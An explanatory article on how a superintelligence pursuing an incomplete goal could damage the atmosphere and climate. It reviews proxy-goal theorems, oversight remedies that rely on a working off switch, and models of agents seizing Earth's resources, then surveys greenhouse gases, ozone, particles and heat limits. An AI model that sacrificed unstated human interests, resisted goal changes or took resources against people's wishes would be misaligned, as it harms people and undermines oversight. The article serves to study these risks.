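# Preventing planetary environmental harm from a superintelligence

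## Why a system's goals can damage what they leave out

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and engineering. Such a system could carry out planet-scale projects that would change the surrounding air, water and heat balance, as heavy industry already does on a smaller scale. Some of these changes would hurt people even though the designers did not intend harm and the system's goal did not include it. Such a change is a side effect, meaning a result of how the system pursues its goal that is not part of the goal itself. Work on preventing side effects at planetary scale draws partly on research into the design of AI goals and partly on the physics and chemistry of the Earth.

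In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) imagines people asking a machine to counter the ocean acidification caused by higher carbon dioxide levels. The machine develops a catalyst that greatly speeds up a reaction between ocean and atmosphere, which returns the oceans to their old acidity. But the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, "leaving us to asphyxiate slowly and painfully".

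The example works as an illustration, but the figure does not support the ending Russell gives it. Breathing depends on the partial pressure of oxygen, the part of the air's pressure that oxygen contributes. At sea level this is about 21 kilopascals, and losing a quarter of it would leave about 16. Total air pressure falls to three quarters of its sea-level value at roughly 2,400 metres, so people on the coast would get about as much oxygen from each breath as people at that altitude get today. Mexico City, at about 2,240 metres, and Bogotá, at about 2,600, each have millions of residents. Healthy people on the coast would feel short of breath for a while and then mostly adapt.

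People who already live at high altitude would fare much worse. By the same calculation, Bogotá would have the oxygen now found at about 4,800 metres, the height of Mont Blanc's summit. La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, would have the oxygen now found at 5,800 metres, which is higher than any permanent settlement on Earth. The reaction would therefore probably empty some highland cities and endanger people with heart or lung disease nearly everywhere, but it would leave most of humanity alive. That is still a catastrophe, though a different one from the book's. Telling them apart requires working out the harm from the physics and physiology, because the figure "a quarter of the oxygen" is a poor guide to how severe it would be.

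The example does get the general form of the mistake right. The request covered the acidity of the sea but not oxygen. Such a request is usually called a proxy goal, meaning the goal that designers actually give a system, which covers only some of the things people care about.

### Three meanings of "small"

A side effect can be small in at least three senses and still do harm. It can be small relative to the system's own activity. A plant that lets one part in a thousand of its material escape is fairly clean, but if it handles billions of tonnes a year, millions of tonnes escape. A side effect can also be small relative to the planet. The missing oxygen in Russell's example is only about one in twenty of the molecules in the air, and some gases harm people at a few parts per million. Finally, a change can be hard to see but have a large effect on the human body. The loss of oxygen would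 not change how the sky over La Paz looks.

Being small in one of these senses is no evidence of being small in the others. For example, a rule that capped emissions at some fraction of a system's output would limit the first quantity, but the dose that people breathe could still grow with the output. Harm to people ultimately depends only on the effect on their bodies, or on the food, water and shelter they need.

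### Why omitted variables go to extremes

Russell claims that when designers leave something out of an objective, the system will often find a best solution that pushes the missing thing "to an extreme value". His example is a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes the request literally, it drives at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to keep its speed up. Designers keep adding considerations until the car drives roughly like a skilled human in a bit of a hurry.

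A system that maximises a score will sacrifice any amount of what the score leaves out for even a small gain in what it counts. Suppose the score counts only tonnes of steel, and the furnace filters use power that could make more steel. Switching off a filter raises the score slightly and makes the air worse. Because the score doesn't include air quality, switching off another filter is just as worthwhile by that score when the air is already foul as when it was clean. A human manager would stop at some point because each further loss of clean air hurts more than the last, but the system would continue until every filter was off.

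Engineers can find the considerations missing from a self-driving car's goals one at a time, because driving has local effects and they can test the car in simulators and over millions of miles with professional drivers ready to take over. For systems with a global impact, Russell writes, "there are no simulators and no do-overs". He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who observed in 1964 that a partial view of human purposes had been fairly harmless in the past only because technical limits kept people from acting on it fully. On this view, people have long had incomplete goals, and a superintelligence would remove the limits that kept the harm small.

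### The loss in a simple model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this reasoning. It describes a state of the world by L attributes. People's utility U, a number for how good a state is for them, rises with every attribute. A constraint limits which states are possible, so that more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give the system a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The model treats the system as a black box that raises the proxy utility step by step and eventually approaches the highest value the constraint allows.

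Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute its proxy goal omits is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final. They add that the result "may not even be suboptimal", since the minimum might be tolerable.

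Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the final state is bad. For any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually brings people down to that level or below it, provided that two things hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, that is closed and bounded, for every u.)
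- At least one unmentioned attribute has a floor that is low enough, so that things become very bad before the attribute reaches it.

Under these conditions, designers cannot prevent the harm by choosing different attributes or a different optimisation method, as long as the proxy stays fixed and incomplete. If the compactness condition fails, a system can optimise at least one incomplete proxy as far as possible while people's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

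An example with two attributes shows how the damage happens. A factory's output p and the local air quality q are never negative and share a fixed budget, p² + q² = 100. The budget is adapted from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender, which has four attributes whose squares may sum to at most 100. People value p + q, but the system's goal includes only p. The system starts at p = 6 and q = 8.

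| Output p | Air quality q | Value to people, p + q | Air lost per further unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 | 0.75 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1.00 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 | 1.33 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.06 |
| 9.90 | 1.41 | 11.31 | 7.02 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | no further output possible |

At first people gain, because each added unit of output uses up only three quarters of a unit of air. Their net gain peaks at p = q = 7.07, falls to zero at p = 8, and then becomes a loss. The last tenth of a unit of output uses up 1.41 units of air, fourteen times the output gained. The goal and the system stay the same throughout, and an inspector who watched only the first stretch would have good grounds for thinking that the goal served people well.

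In the paper, an attribute's sensitivity is the utility that people gain from it per unit of budget, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), where sᵢ is the attribute and C the constraint. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/(2p) for output and 1/(2q) for air. They start at 1/12 and 1/16, so budget spent on output adds more utility. The turning point comes when output and air are both 7.07 and the sensitivities are equal. After that, each step takes budget from air, where it would add more utility, and spends it on output. One should expect this kind of overshoot wherever the next unit of a good is worth less than the last or uses more of the budget, which is true of most goods.

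The figures also understate the danger. Value stops falling at 10 because air quality cannot go below zero and because the sum p + q lets output make up for lost air quality without limit. If q = 0 meant air that nobody could breathe, ten units of output would not be worth 10, and the true loss would be far greater than four units out of fourteen. The condition about a low floor matters because the harm in the final state depends on how bad the lowest possible level is.

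### Two remedies and what they require

One response is to stop optimising early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose objectives diverge from human preferences, lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among the studies that would reduce the risk by limiting how hard a system optimises. In the table, a system too weak to get past p = 7 does only good. The two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves analyse change the set-up without weakening the system.

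One remedy requires the system to keep every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was. This is safe, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it sometimes yields no improvement. In the example, the factory at (6, 8) has already spent its budget, so with air held at 8 it cannot raise output, and value stays at 14. Had it started at (4, 8), with budget left over, output could have risen to 6 and value from 12 to 14. The system must also leave alone many things that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard as the hard part. Impact penalties originated in attempts to do this by restricting change to the world as a whole.

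The other remedy is for people to check the state of the world at fixed intervals and either confirm the goal, replace it or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing on its own, because a sufficiently perverse system could raise output slightly while destroying a huge amount of clean air before the first check. Against such a system, the best outcome people can guarantee is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the system gives up an unmentioned attribute only when that serves the proxy. People can then steadily improve their situation by including in the goal, at each interval, the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. In the example, they would ask for more output until p reached about 7.07 and then stop.

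This works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to inspect it and respond. If the factory can go from 6 to 9 between two inspections, value will already be at 13.36 when the inspectors arrive. This condition limits a superintelligence's speed, which is much of its appeal. The off switch must also work, so the system must not obstruct people who want to change its goal.

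Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each interval, people name the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system trades between those two while holding the others fixed. Under further assumptions about the curvature of U and C, this process converges to the best state the constraint permits. But the result requires the assumptions behind both remedies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that each remedy is a serious challenge to put into practice.

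### Regions that hold useful resources

In the steel example, air quality suffers because keeping the air clean takes power that could go to output. A system can also damage a neglected part of the world because that part is useful to it, like the oxygen that the reaction consumes in Russell's story.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) study this route in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, using a model universe divided into separate regions. An agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, can act in each region, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. It scores the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. They show when such an agent will still interfere with a region to which it is indifferent.

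Their central notion is the "cheap lunch", a course of action in a region that returns all the resources it uses and yields more. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first but later produces more than it used. If a cheap lunch does not interfere with the agent's plans elsewhere, at least one of the agent's best plans takes it. This result is weak because an equally good plan may leave the region untouched. A stronger theorem shows that if resources from the region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, every best plan exploits the region.

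A further theorem covers an agent that has some concern for the inhabited region. Suppose the state of the region can change the agent's score by at most 5 points, and using the region's resources elsewhere would add more than 5. Every best plan again takes the resources. A little concern for the region therefore does not protect it when its resources are valuable enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe of bits. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, and it can spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score counts the 1s, weighted by region. If the inhabited region has a weight of zero and the other regions contain at least m cells that start as 0, every best plan burns all the cells in the inhabited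 region, or all but one. If the inhabited region's weight is above zero, the best plan leaves at most one 0 there, and every other cell ends up as a 1 or an X. Either way, residents who liked a particular mixture of 0s and 1s lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the Earth would be protected only if exploiting it took more resources than it yielded, which they think unlikely. The abundance of energy in space, a common reason for expecting a powerful system to leave the Earth alone, would not change this. By the figures they cite, each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds on the order of 100 million joules of chemical energy. They similarly argue that trade would keep the peace only as long as it brought the system more than taking would, which may not be long if the system is much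 stronger than all of humanity together.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say themselves that the mathematics here is easy, and the result's relevance depends on how well the model fits the world. The model's agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and they acknowledge that the model cannot be used to determine when a limited system would begin to behave this way. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* includes their result in a critique of attempts to prove that AI systems would seek power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* asked how far the result would survive changes to the toy model, but expected the general pattern to hold in many such models. Another simplification matters more for environmental harm, and it probably makes the model understate that harm. Regions in the model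 affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources, whereas real air and heat move between regions, so an agent could ruin the inhabited region without ever acting there.

### Where the arguments fail

All this is reasoning from premises, and in some ordinary circumstances the premises are false.

If a system's goal can be fully met, the pressure on what the goal leaves out ends once the system meets it. If the factory's goal were an output of 7 and no more, it would stop with air quality at 7.14 and a value just above 14.1. With a target of 9.9, it would also stop, but at a value of 11.3. A target therefore helps if it is modest enough, but it does less to control how the system reaches it. A machine can complete the goal of restoring the acidity of the oceans, but in Russell's story the oxygen disappears in the process. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a related doubt about systems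 that accept any plan above a certain score, because such a system could accept a plan to build a second, powerful system that does maximise.

Some variables have no connection to a system's goal, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes the strong assumption that every attribute draws on the same budget. Changing the tilt of the Earth's axis would not help a system make steel, so a steelmaking system has no reason to do it. Some connections even benefit people. For example, a system that runs on solar power does better under clear skies. To judge whether a given variable is at risk, someone therefore has to trace its physical connection to the goal. A superintelligence would presumably find connections that human engineers have missed, so a list of safe variables drawn up today deserves only moderate trust.

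An extreme may also be harmless. Suppose a law of nature or an enforced rule keeps air quality in the example from falling below 6. The system still pushes air quality to its minimum, as the first theorem requires, and ends at (8, 6) with a value of 14, no worse than at the start. A minimum of 7 would leave people slightly better off than at the start.

### Five views of prevention

Proposals for preventing planetary harm address different parts of this reasoning. One holds that the system must care about people, so that oxygen matters to it even if nobody remembered to mention it. Another uses an impact penalty, which lowers the system's score in proportion to how much it changes the world. A third would set numerical limits in advance for air, heat and sunlight, and check every plan against them. A fourth would have the system ask people before it does anything that cannot be undone. The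 last holds that limits must apply to the combined effects of all AI systems, because a hundred factories can each stay within a safe limit and together ruin the air.

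## Small changes in the air that harm people

The harm from a small change in the air depends mostly on which substance changes. Nitrogen and oxygen make up about 99% of dry air, and people wouldn't notice a small drop in either. The substances that do the most harm when their levels change are in the remaining 1%, some at less than one molecule in a billion.

Carbon dioxide is the best-known case. Before industry, the air contained about 280 parts per million (ppm). *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the global average for 2025 at 425.6 ppm. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) gives a monthly average of 431.44 ppm for June 2026 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where scientists have measured the gas directly for longest. The rise in the global average is 0.015% of the air, and it has changed the climate. If oxygen fell by the same share of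 the air, each breath at sea level would contain about 0.07% less oxygen, the same reduction a person gets by climbing six metres of stairs.

### How carbon dioxide traps heat

The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates an equal amount of energy to space as infrared. Nitrogen and oxygen molecules absorb almost no infrared, but carbon dioxide absorbs it strongly at wavelengths around 15 micrometres. At those wavelengths, the radiation that escapes to space comes mostly from a level high in the atmosphere, with little carbon dioxide above it to absorb the radiation. Adding carbon dioxide raises that level into colder air, which radiates less. The planet then loses less energy than it receives, so it warms until the two balance again.

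Radiative forcing is the size of this change in the energy balance, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, before the temperature has responded. For carbon dioxide, Myhre and colleagues (1998), in *New estimates of radiative forcing due to well mixed greenhouse gases*, gave a simple formula:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

C₀ is the old concentration and C is the new one. A rise from 280 to 425 ppm gives 5.35 × ln(1.52), or about 2.2 W/m². Forster and colleagues report a slightly higher figure, 2.37 W/m², because they start from a lower concentration in 1750 and include fast adjustments in the atmosphere, such as changes in clouds.

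Because the relationship is logarithmic, equal percentage increases in carbon dioxide have equal effects. Each doubling adds 3.7 W/m², because the gas already absorbs nearly everything at the centre of its band and extra molecules act mainly at the edges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that a doubling eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or roughly 0.8°C for each watt per square metre. The warming takes time because the ocean absorbs most of the surplus heat. Forster and colleagues estimate that total human forcing reached 3.10 W/m² in 2025, when human-induced warming was 1.37°C.

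### Rarer gases with stronger effects

Other greenhouse gases absorb at wavelengths where the air is otherwise fairly transparent, so each extra molecule traps more heat. The forcings below come from Forster and colleagues, and the last column shows each forcing divided by the gas's increase since 1750.

| Gas | Increase since 1750 | Forcing, W/m² | Effect per added molecule (carbon dioxide = 1) |
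|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 147 ppm | 2.37 | 1 |
| Methane | 1.2 ppm | 0.57 | about 30 |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.07 ppm | 0.23 | about 200 |
| Halogenated gases | about 0.0014 ppm | 0.41 | about 18,000 |

Halogenated gases contain fluorine, chlorine or bromine. Their combined increase is about one hundred-thousandth of the increase in carbon dioxide, yet they produce a sixth as much forcing.

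Gas wells, pipelines, landfills and livestock emit methane. Reactions in the lower atmosphere remove it in about a decade, so its effect fades fairly soon after emissions stop. The same reactions help form ozone near the ground, which damages people's lungs when they breathe it.

Nitrous oxide comes mainly from fertilised soil, and also from factories that make nitric acid and nylon. It stays in the air for more than a century before sunlight breaks it down in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where some of the products destroy ozone. An industry that does no farming might emit little of it, though one that makes nitrogen chemicals in bulk would emit more.

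The gases used in chipmaking matter more for an industry built around computers. To etch a circuit, chipmakers pass a gas such as carbon tetrafluoride through an electric discharge. The discharge breaks the molecules apart and frees fluorine, which combines with silicon and removes it as another gas. Chipmakers use nitrogen trifluoride in much the same way to clean their chambers. Some of the gas passes through intact, and fragments can recombine into carbon tetrafluoride. Treatment units on the exhaust use energy and can destroy most of what is left, but never all of it.

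Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks down carbon tetrafluoride, and it lasts for about 50,000 years, compared with about 500 for nitrogen trifluoride. It therefore only accumulates on any timescale that people plan for. Forster and colleagues found that perfluorocarbons, the family that includes carbon tetrafluoride, rose from 109.7 to 118.9 parts per trillion between 2019 and 2025, measured as the equivalent amount of carbon tetrafluoride. This increase of about 140,000 tonnes came from aluminium smelters as well as chip plants, and added only about 0.001 W/m² of radiative forcing. At that pace, adding another 1 W/m² would take over 6,000 years. An industry a hundred times larger with the same leak rate would add that much in under 70 years, and the warming would last for tens of thousands of years.

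Emissions of these gases are also hard to account for. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaty, the treaty's parties met in November 2026 and discussed a persistent gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, another potent fluorinated gas, and the amount observed in the air.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. If all the ozone above a typical place were brought to sea-level pressure at 0°C, it would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick, or 300 Dobson units. A thinner layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which increases skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

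Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then goes through two reactions:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these reactions turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is left unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times before it ends up in a less reactive compound. An industrial release of a catalyst like this can therefore alter much more of the air than the same amount of a substance that is used up when it reacts.

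Over Antarctica, clouds form in the stratosphere during the cold winter, and reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine compounds back into active ones. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce there, so most of the ozone loss comes from a related cycle in which two ClO molecules combine and sunlight frees their chlorine again. The Ozone Secretariat says that a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air. Scientists define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing*.

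In 2026 the vortex was unusually strong, and the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at its height, the seventh largest in 48 years of records. Its lowest reading was 105 Dobson units, compared with a record low of 92 in 2006, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). Paul Newman, a NASA ozone scientist quoted by The Pulse of NH, estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

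At its peak, the chlorine that industry had added to the air weighed only about 20 million tonnes. In 2024 the ozone hole was missing at most 46.1 million tonnes of ozone (Down To Earth, *World Ozone Day*), or about 1.4% of all the ozone on Earth. Few people live under the hole, and over populated latitudes the loss was only a few per cent. Without regulation, the loss would have kept growing. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated emissions that grew by 3% a year and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065.

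Emissions did not grow like that, and the ozone layer is expected to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Small leaks from factories could delay this recovery. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its drafters expected only 0.5% to escape. A study in *Nature Communications*, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), puts the real share at about 3.6%. It also found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, although earlier projections showed a decline. At current rates, the leaks would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

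### Particles high up and at street level

Sulphur dioxide turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect sunlight. Rain washes the droplets out of the lower atmosphere within days, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, so they last there for a year or two. In 1815 the volcano Tambora put about 60 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the next summer was so cold that crops failed in Europe and New England. People released more than that in 2019, 80.9 million tonnes according to Forster and colleagues, but they released it close to the ground, where it did not cause a similarly cold summer.

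Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying sulphur dioxide from aircraft, which is usually called solar geoengineering. The droplets would reflect sunlight, but they would also warm the stratosphere and, like polar clouds, provide surfaces on which chlorine becomes active. Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows Ozone Layer Recovery Effort 'Sets a Precedent'* reported that the 2022 scientific assessment of the ozone layer warned of such effects on ozone, temperature and circulation. The 2026 edition also covers the subject, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

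When people breathe in particles at street level, those under 2.5 micrometres across reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Some enter the blood, where they promote inflammation, heart disease and stroke. *Long-term exposure to PM and all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Chen and Hoek, 2020) pooled studies and found that death rates were about 8% higher for every additional 10 micrograms of these particles per cubic metre of air. Ten micrograms is eight parts in a billion of that air by weight. Keeping that much in the air over all the world's land, to a height of one kilometre, would take only 1.5 million tonnes of dust and smoke at any moment.

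These studies compare people in more and less polluted places, so other differences between the places may account for part of the measured effect. The particles also vary in composition, and dust from future machines could be more or less toxic than today's soot. The estimate is still good enough to rank fine particle pollution among the easiest ways for an industry to kill people by accident.

### Humidity and the body's cooling

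A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat. When the air is warmer than the skin, the body can lose this heat only by evaporating sweat. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air moving past it, measures how well evaporation can cool the body. In dry air it is far below the ordinary temperature.

Skin stays at about 35°C when the body's core is at 37°C. If the wet-bulb temperature is also 35°C, sweating cannot remove any heat, even for a naked person in the shade with a fan. Sherwood and Huber (2010) proposed this as a limit to adaptation in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*. They calculated that some regions would pass this limit with global warming of about 7°C, and most places where people now live would pass it with 11 to 12°C.

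Later experiments found that people can fail to keep a stable core temperature at wet-bulb temperatures well below 35°C. In *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022), Vecellio and colleagues had volunteers do light exercise, equal to everyday activity, in a climate chamber. Each volunteer swallowed a capsule that measured core temperature, and the researchers raised the heat or humidity in steps until that temperature no longer levelled off. In humid conditions this happened at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C. In hotter, drier air it happened at 25 to 28°C, because people could not sweat as fast as the air could evaporate the sweat.

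At the 35°C limit, even a resting body that sweats perfectly overheats. At the lower figures, an active young adult's core temperature starts to climb, which is dangerous over hours but not immediately fatal. Older people sweat less and probably reach that point sooner. About 31°C is the more useful number for planning, and parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf already exceed it at times.

An industry could hardly raise humidity worldwide by releasing steam, since water vapour rains out in about nine days. It could do so indirectly by warming the planet, because air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming. Locally, evaporation that draws its heat from the air leaves the wet-bulb temperature unchanged, since the air cools as it moistens, but steam made with heat from machines raises it. On a 38°C day, raising the wet-bulb temperature from 28 to 31°C across a region 100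 kilometres square would take around 70 million tonnes of added vapour in the lowest kilometre of air, and the vapour would have to be replaced as the wind carried it off.

### Which changes a large industry could cause

In the table below, the threshold for serious harm from greenhouse gases is one additional watt of heating per square metre, which would eventually add about 0.8°C to today's warming. For oxygen and air pressure, the threshold is a loss of a tenth. This is equivalent to living about 900 metres higher and would mainly hurt people who already live at high altitude. The tonnages are amounts in the air at one time, calculated from the atmosphere's mass of about 5,100 trillion tonnes.

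| Component | Present amount | Change that causes serious harm | Tonnes required | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 425.6 ppm | about 88 ppm more | 680 billion | centuries to millennia |
| Methane | 1.94 ppm | about 3 ppm more | 8 billion | about a decade |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.34 ppm | about 0.4 ppm more | 3 billion | over a century |
| Long-lived fluorinated gases | well under 0.001 ppm | 0.002 to 0.01 ppm more | 45 to 160 million | 500 to 50,000 years |
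| Stratospheric ozone | about 300 Dobson units | 0.003 ppm of added chlorine, enough for an Antarctic hole | 20 million, of chlorine | decades to a century |
| Stratospheric particles | little between eruptions | a layer like Tambora's | 60 million, of sulphur dioxide | one to two years |
| Fine particles near the ground | about 30 micrograms per cubic metre where people live | 10 micrograms more | 1.5 million over all land | days |
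| Water vapour | 13 trillion tonnes | wet-bulb temperature above about 31°C for hours | 70 million for one region | hours to days |
| Oxygen | 20.9% | a tenth less | 120 trillion | thousands of years or more |
| Total pressure | 101 kilopascals | a tenth less | 510 trillion | millions of years |

Fine particles harm people in the smallest amounts, and mining, construction and transport all produce them. They clear within days, so stopping the source could quickly end most of the exposure, though it would not reverse the deaths. Fluorinated gases build up slowly and don't hurt people who breathe them at these concentrations, but gas released by mistake could stay in the air for longer than recorded history. A rule that set the same limit in tonnes for both would be too lenient on one or needlessly strict on the other.

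Trapping another watt of heat per square metre would take far more carbon dioxide than other greenhouse gases, but people are on course to emit that much. At the average rate since 2019, they would do so in about 34 years. Whether a vast automated industry would speed this up depends mostly on its energy source. If it ran on sunlight or nuclear power, its remaining carbon dioxide emissions would come from processes such as cement-making. Direct heating and rocket pollution might then become larger concerns.

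Oxygen is hard to deplete. Burning fossil fuels uses about 40 billion tonnes of it a year, so losing a tenth of the oxygen in the air would take about 3,000 years at today's rate. Burning fuel a hundred times faster would cut that to 30 years, but the fuel would run out first. Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, a high estimate of all the fossil fuel in the ground, would use up only 1.6% of the oxygen, and the carbon dioxide would wreck the climate long before then. Total air pressure is even harder to reduce. Fertiliser makers take more nitrogen from the air than any other industry, yet at today's rate they would need over three million years to remove a tenth of the atmosphere's mass.

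These verdicts cover known kinds of industry. In their 1923 textbook *Thermodynamics*, Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall noted that air and seawater would turn into dilute nitric acid given a suitable catalyst. Nitrogen molecules are so hard to break that the reaction does not happen without one. Such a catalyst would use up oxygen without any fuel, rather like the one in Russell's story, though it would make the sea more acidic. No known catalyst works at anything like that scale. A large loss of oxygen is therefore implausible as a by-product of ordinary production, and the risk to watch for is a new self-sustaining reaction.

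### When a mask comes off

Reflective particles can mask warming that greenhouse gases have already made inevitable. Suppose a particle layer offsets 4 W/m², roughly the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and then the spraying stops. The particles fall out within a year or two, but the greenhouse gases stay.

For each degree that the surface warms, the Earth sends about 1.1 W/m² more to space, and about 0.7 W/m² passes into the deep ocean. By a rough calculation, an extra 4 W/m² would therefore warm the surface and upper ocean by 4 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.2°C, mostly within a decade. Human-induced warming currently runs at 0.27°C per decade, according to Forster and colleagues, so the rebound would be about seven times faster. Crops, forests and cities that could adjust to two degrees of warming over a century would have only ten years to do so. *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation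 management* (Jones and colleagues, 2013) describes the same kind of experiment in eleven climate models. The experiment balanced rising carbon dioxide with a dimmer Sun for 50 years, and all the models warmed rapidly when the sunlight was restored.

*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that such a shock would be easier to avoid than it looks. The layer fades over months, which leaves time to resume spraying, and several countries could keep spare aircraft. If the layer masked only a little warming, losing it would cause only a small rebound. This argument is persuasive for a modest programme with several operators, but less so if one system does all the spraying and people have to switch that system off.

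A mild version of the rebound is already happening. New fuel rules cut ships' sulphur dioxide emissions from 10.4 to 2.0 million tonnes between 2019 and 2020. Forster and colleagues estimate that this and other cuts added around 0.1 W/m² of heating between 2020 and 2025. All human-made particles together still mask about 1 W/m² (range 0.4 to 1.6). By the calculation above, removing them all at once would warm the planet by around half a degree within a decade, though it would also prevent millions of deaths from dirty air. A system told only to clean the air would cause that warming as a side effect.

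### Tipping points

In other cases, gradual pressure produces a sudden or lasting change when it passes a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the change reinforces itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The Amazon forest returns much of its rain to the air, so losing trees leaves less rain for those that remain.

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) reviews the evidence on these thresholds. It puts Greenland's at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range from 0.8 to 3°C, and that of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat to northern Europe, at 4°C, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C. The ranges are wide because scientists must rely on models and evidence from the distant past. The loss of Greenland's ice would not be sudden, since it would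 take a thousand years or more to melt even after its loss became inevitable, but the Atlantic circulation could collapse within decades.

Pressures can also combine to cause harm at lower levels of warming. For the Amazon, the same review put the threshold from warming alone at around 3.5°C. According to Qubit's *Gyorsulva destabilizálódó klímára figyelmeztet a 2026-os éghajlatváltozási jelentés* (2026), the 2026 climate report in the journal *BioScience* puts the start of irreversible change at 1.5 to 1.9°C where people are also clearing the forest. A limit based on warming alone would therefore be too high for an industry that also took land.

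Even on the lowest path in the UN's 2026 emissions report, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century before returning to about 1.5°C by 2100, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That peak is within the range of warming in which the Amazon could lose its forest. Lowering the temperature afterwards might not restore the forest, because its own trees produced much of the rain it depended on.

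## Heat, sunlight and orbits

An industry that burned no fossil fuel would stop adding carbon dioxide to the air, but it would still add heat. Nearly all the energy people use on Earth ends up as heat, whether it first turns a motor or runs a computer chip, and this waste heat can leave the planet only as infrared radiation. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that heat from human energy use would rival heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) derives a formula for how much a given amount of energy use would warm the planet.

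### The Earth's energy balance

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface facing the Sun receives about S = 1,360 W/m² of sunlight. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc, but its surface has four times the area of that disc, so the average over the surface is S/4, or 340 W/m². The planet reflects a share A ≈ 0.3 of this, called its albedo, and the remaining (1 − A)S/4, or 238 W/m², warms it.

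A surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is a constant of nature. At the Earth's average of 288 K, or 15°C, this comes to 390 W/m². Because of the greenhouse effect, only a fraction τ of this escapes to space, about 0.61 today. If Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface, the temperature settles where heat gained equals heat lost:

(1 − A)S/4 + Q = τσT⁴

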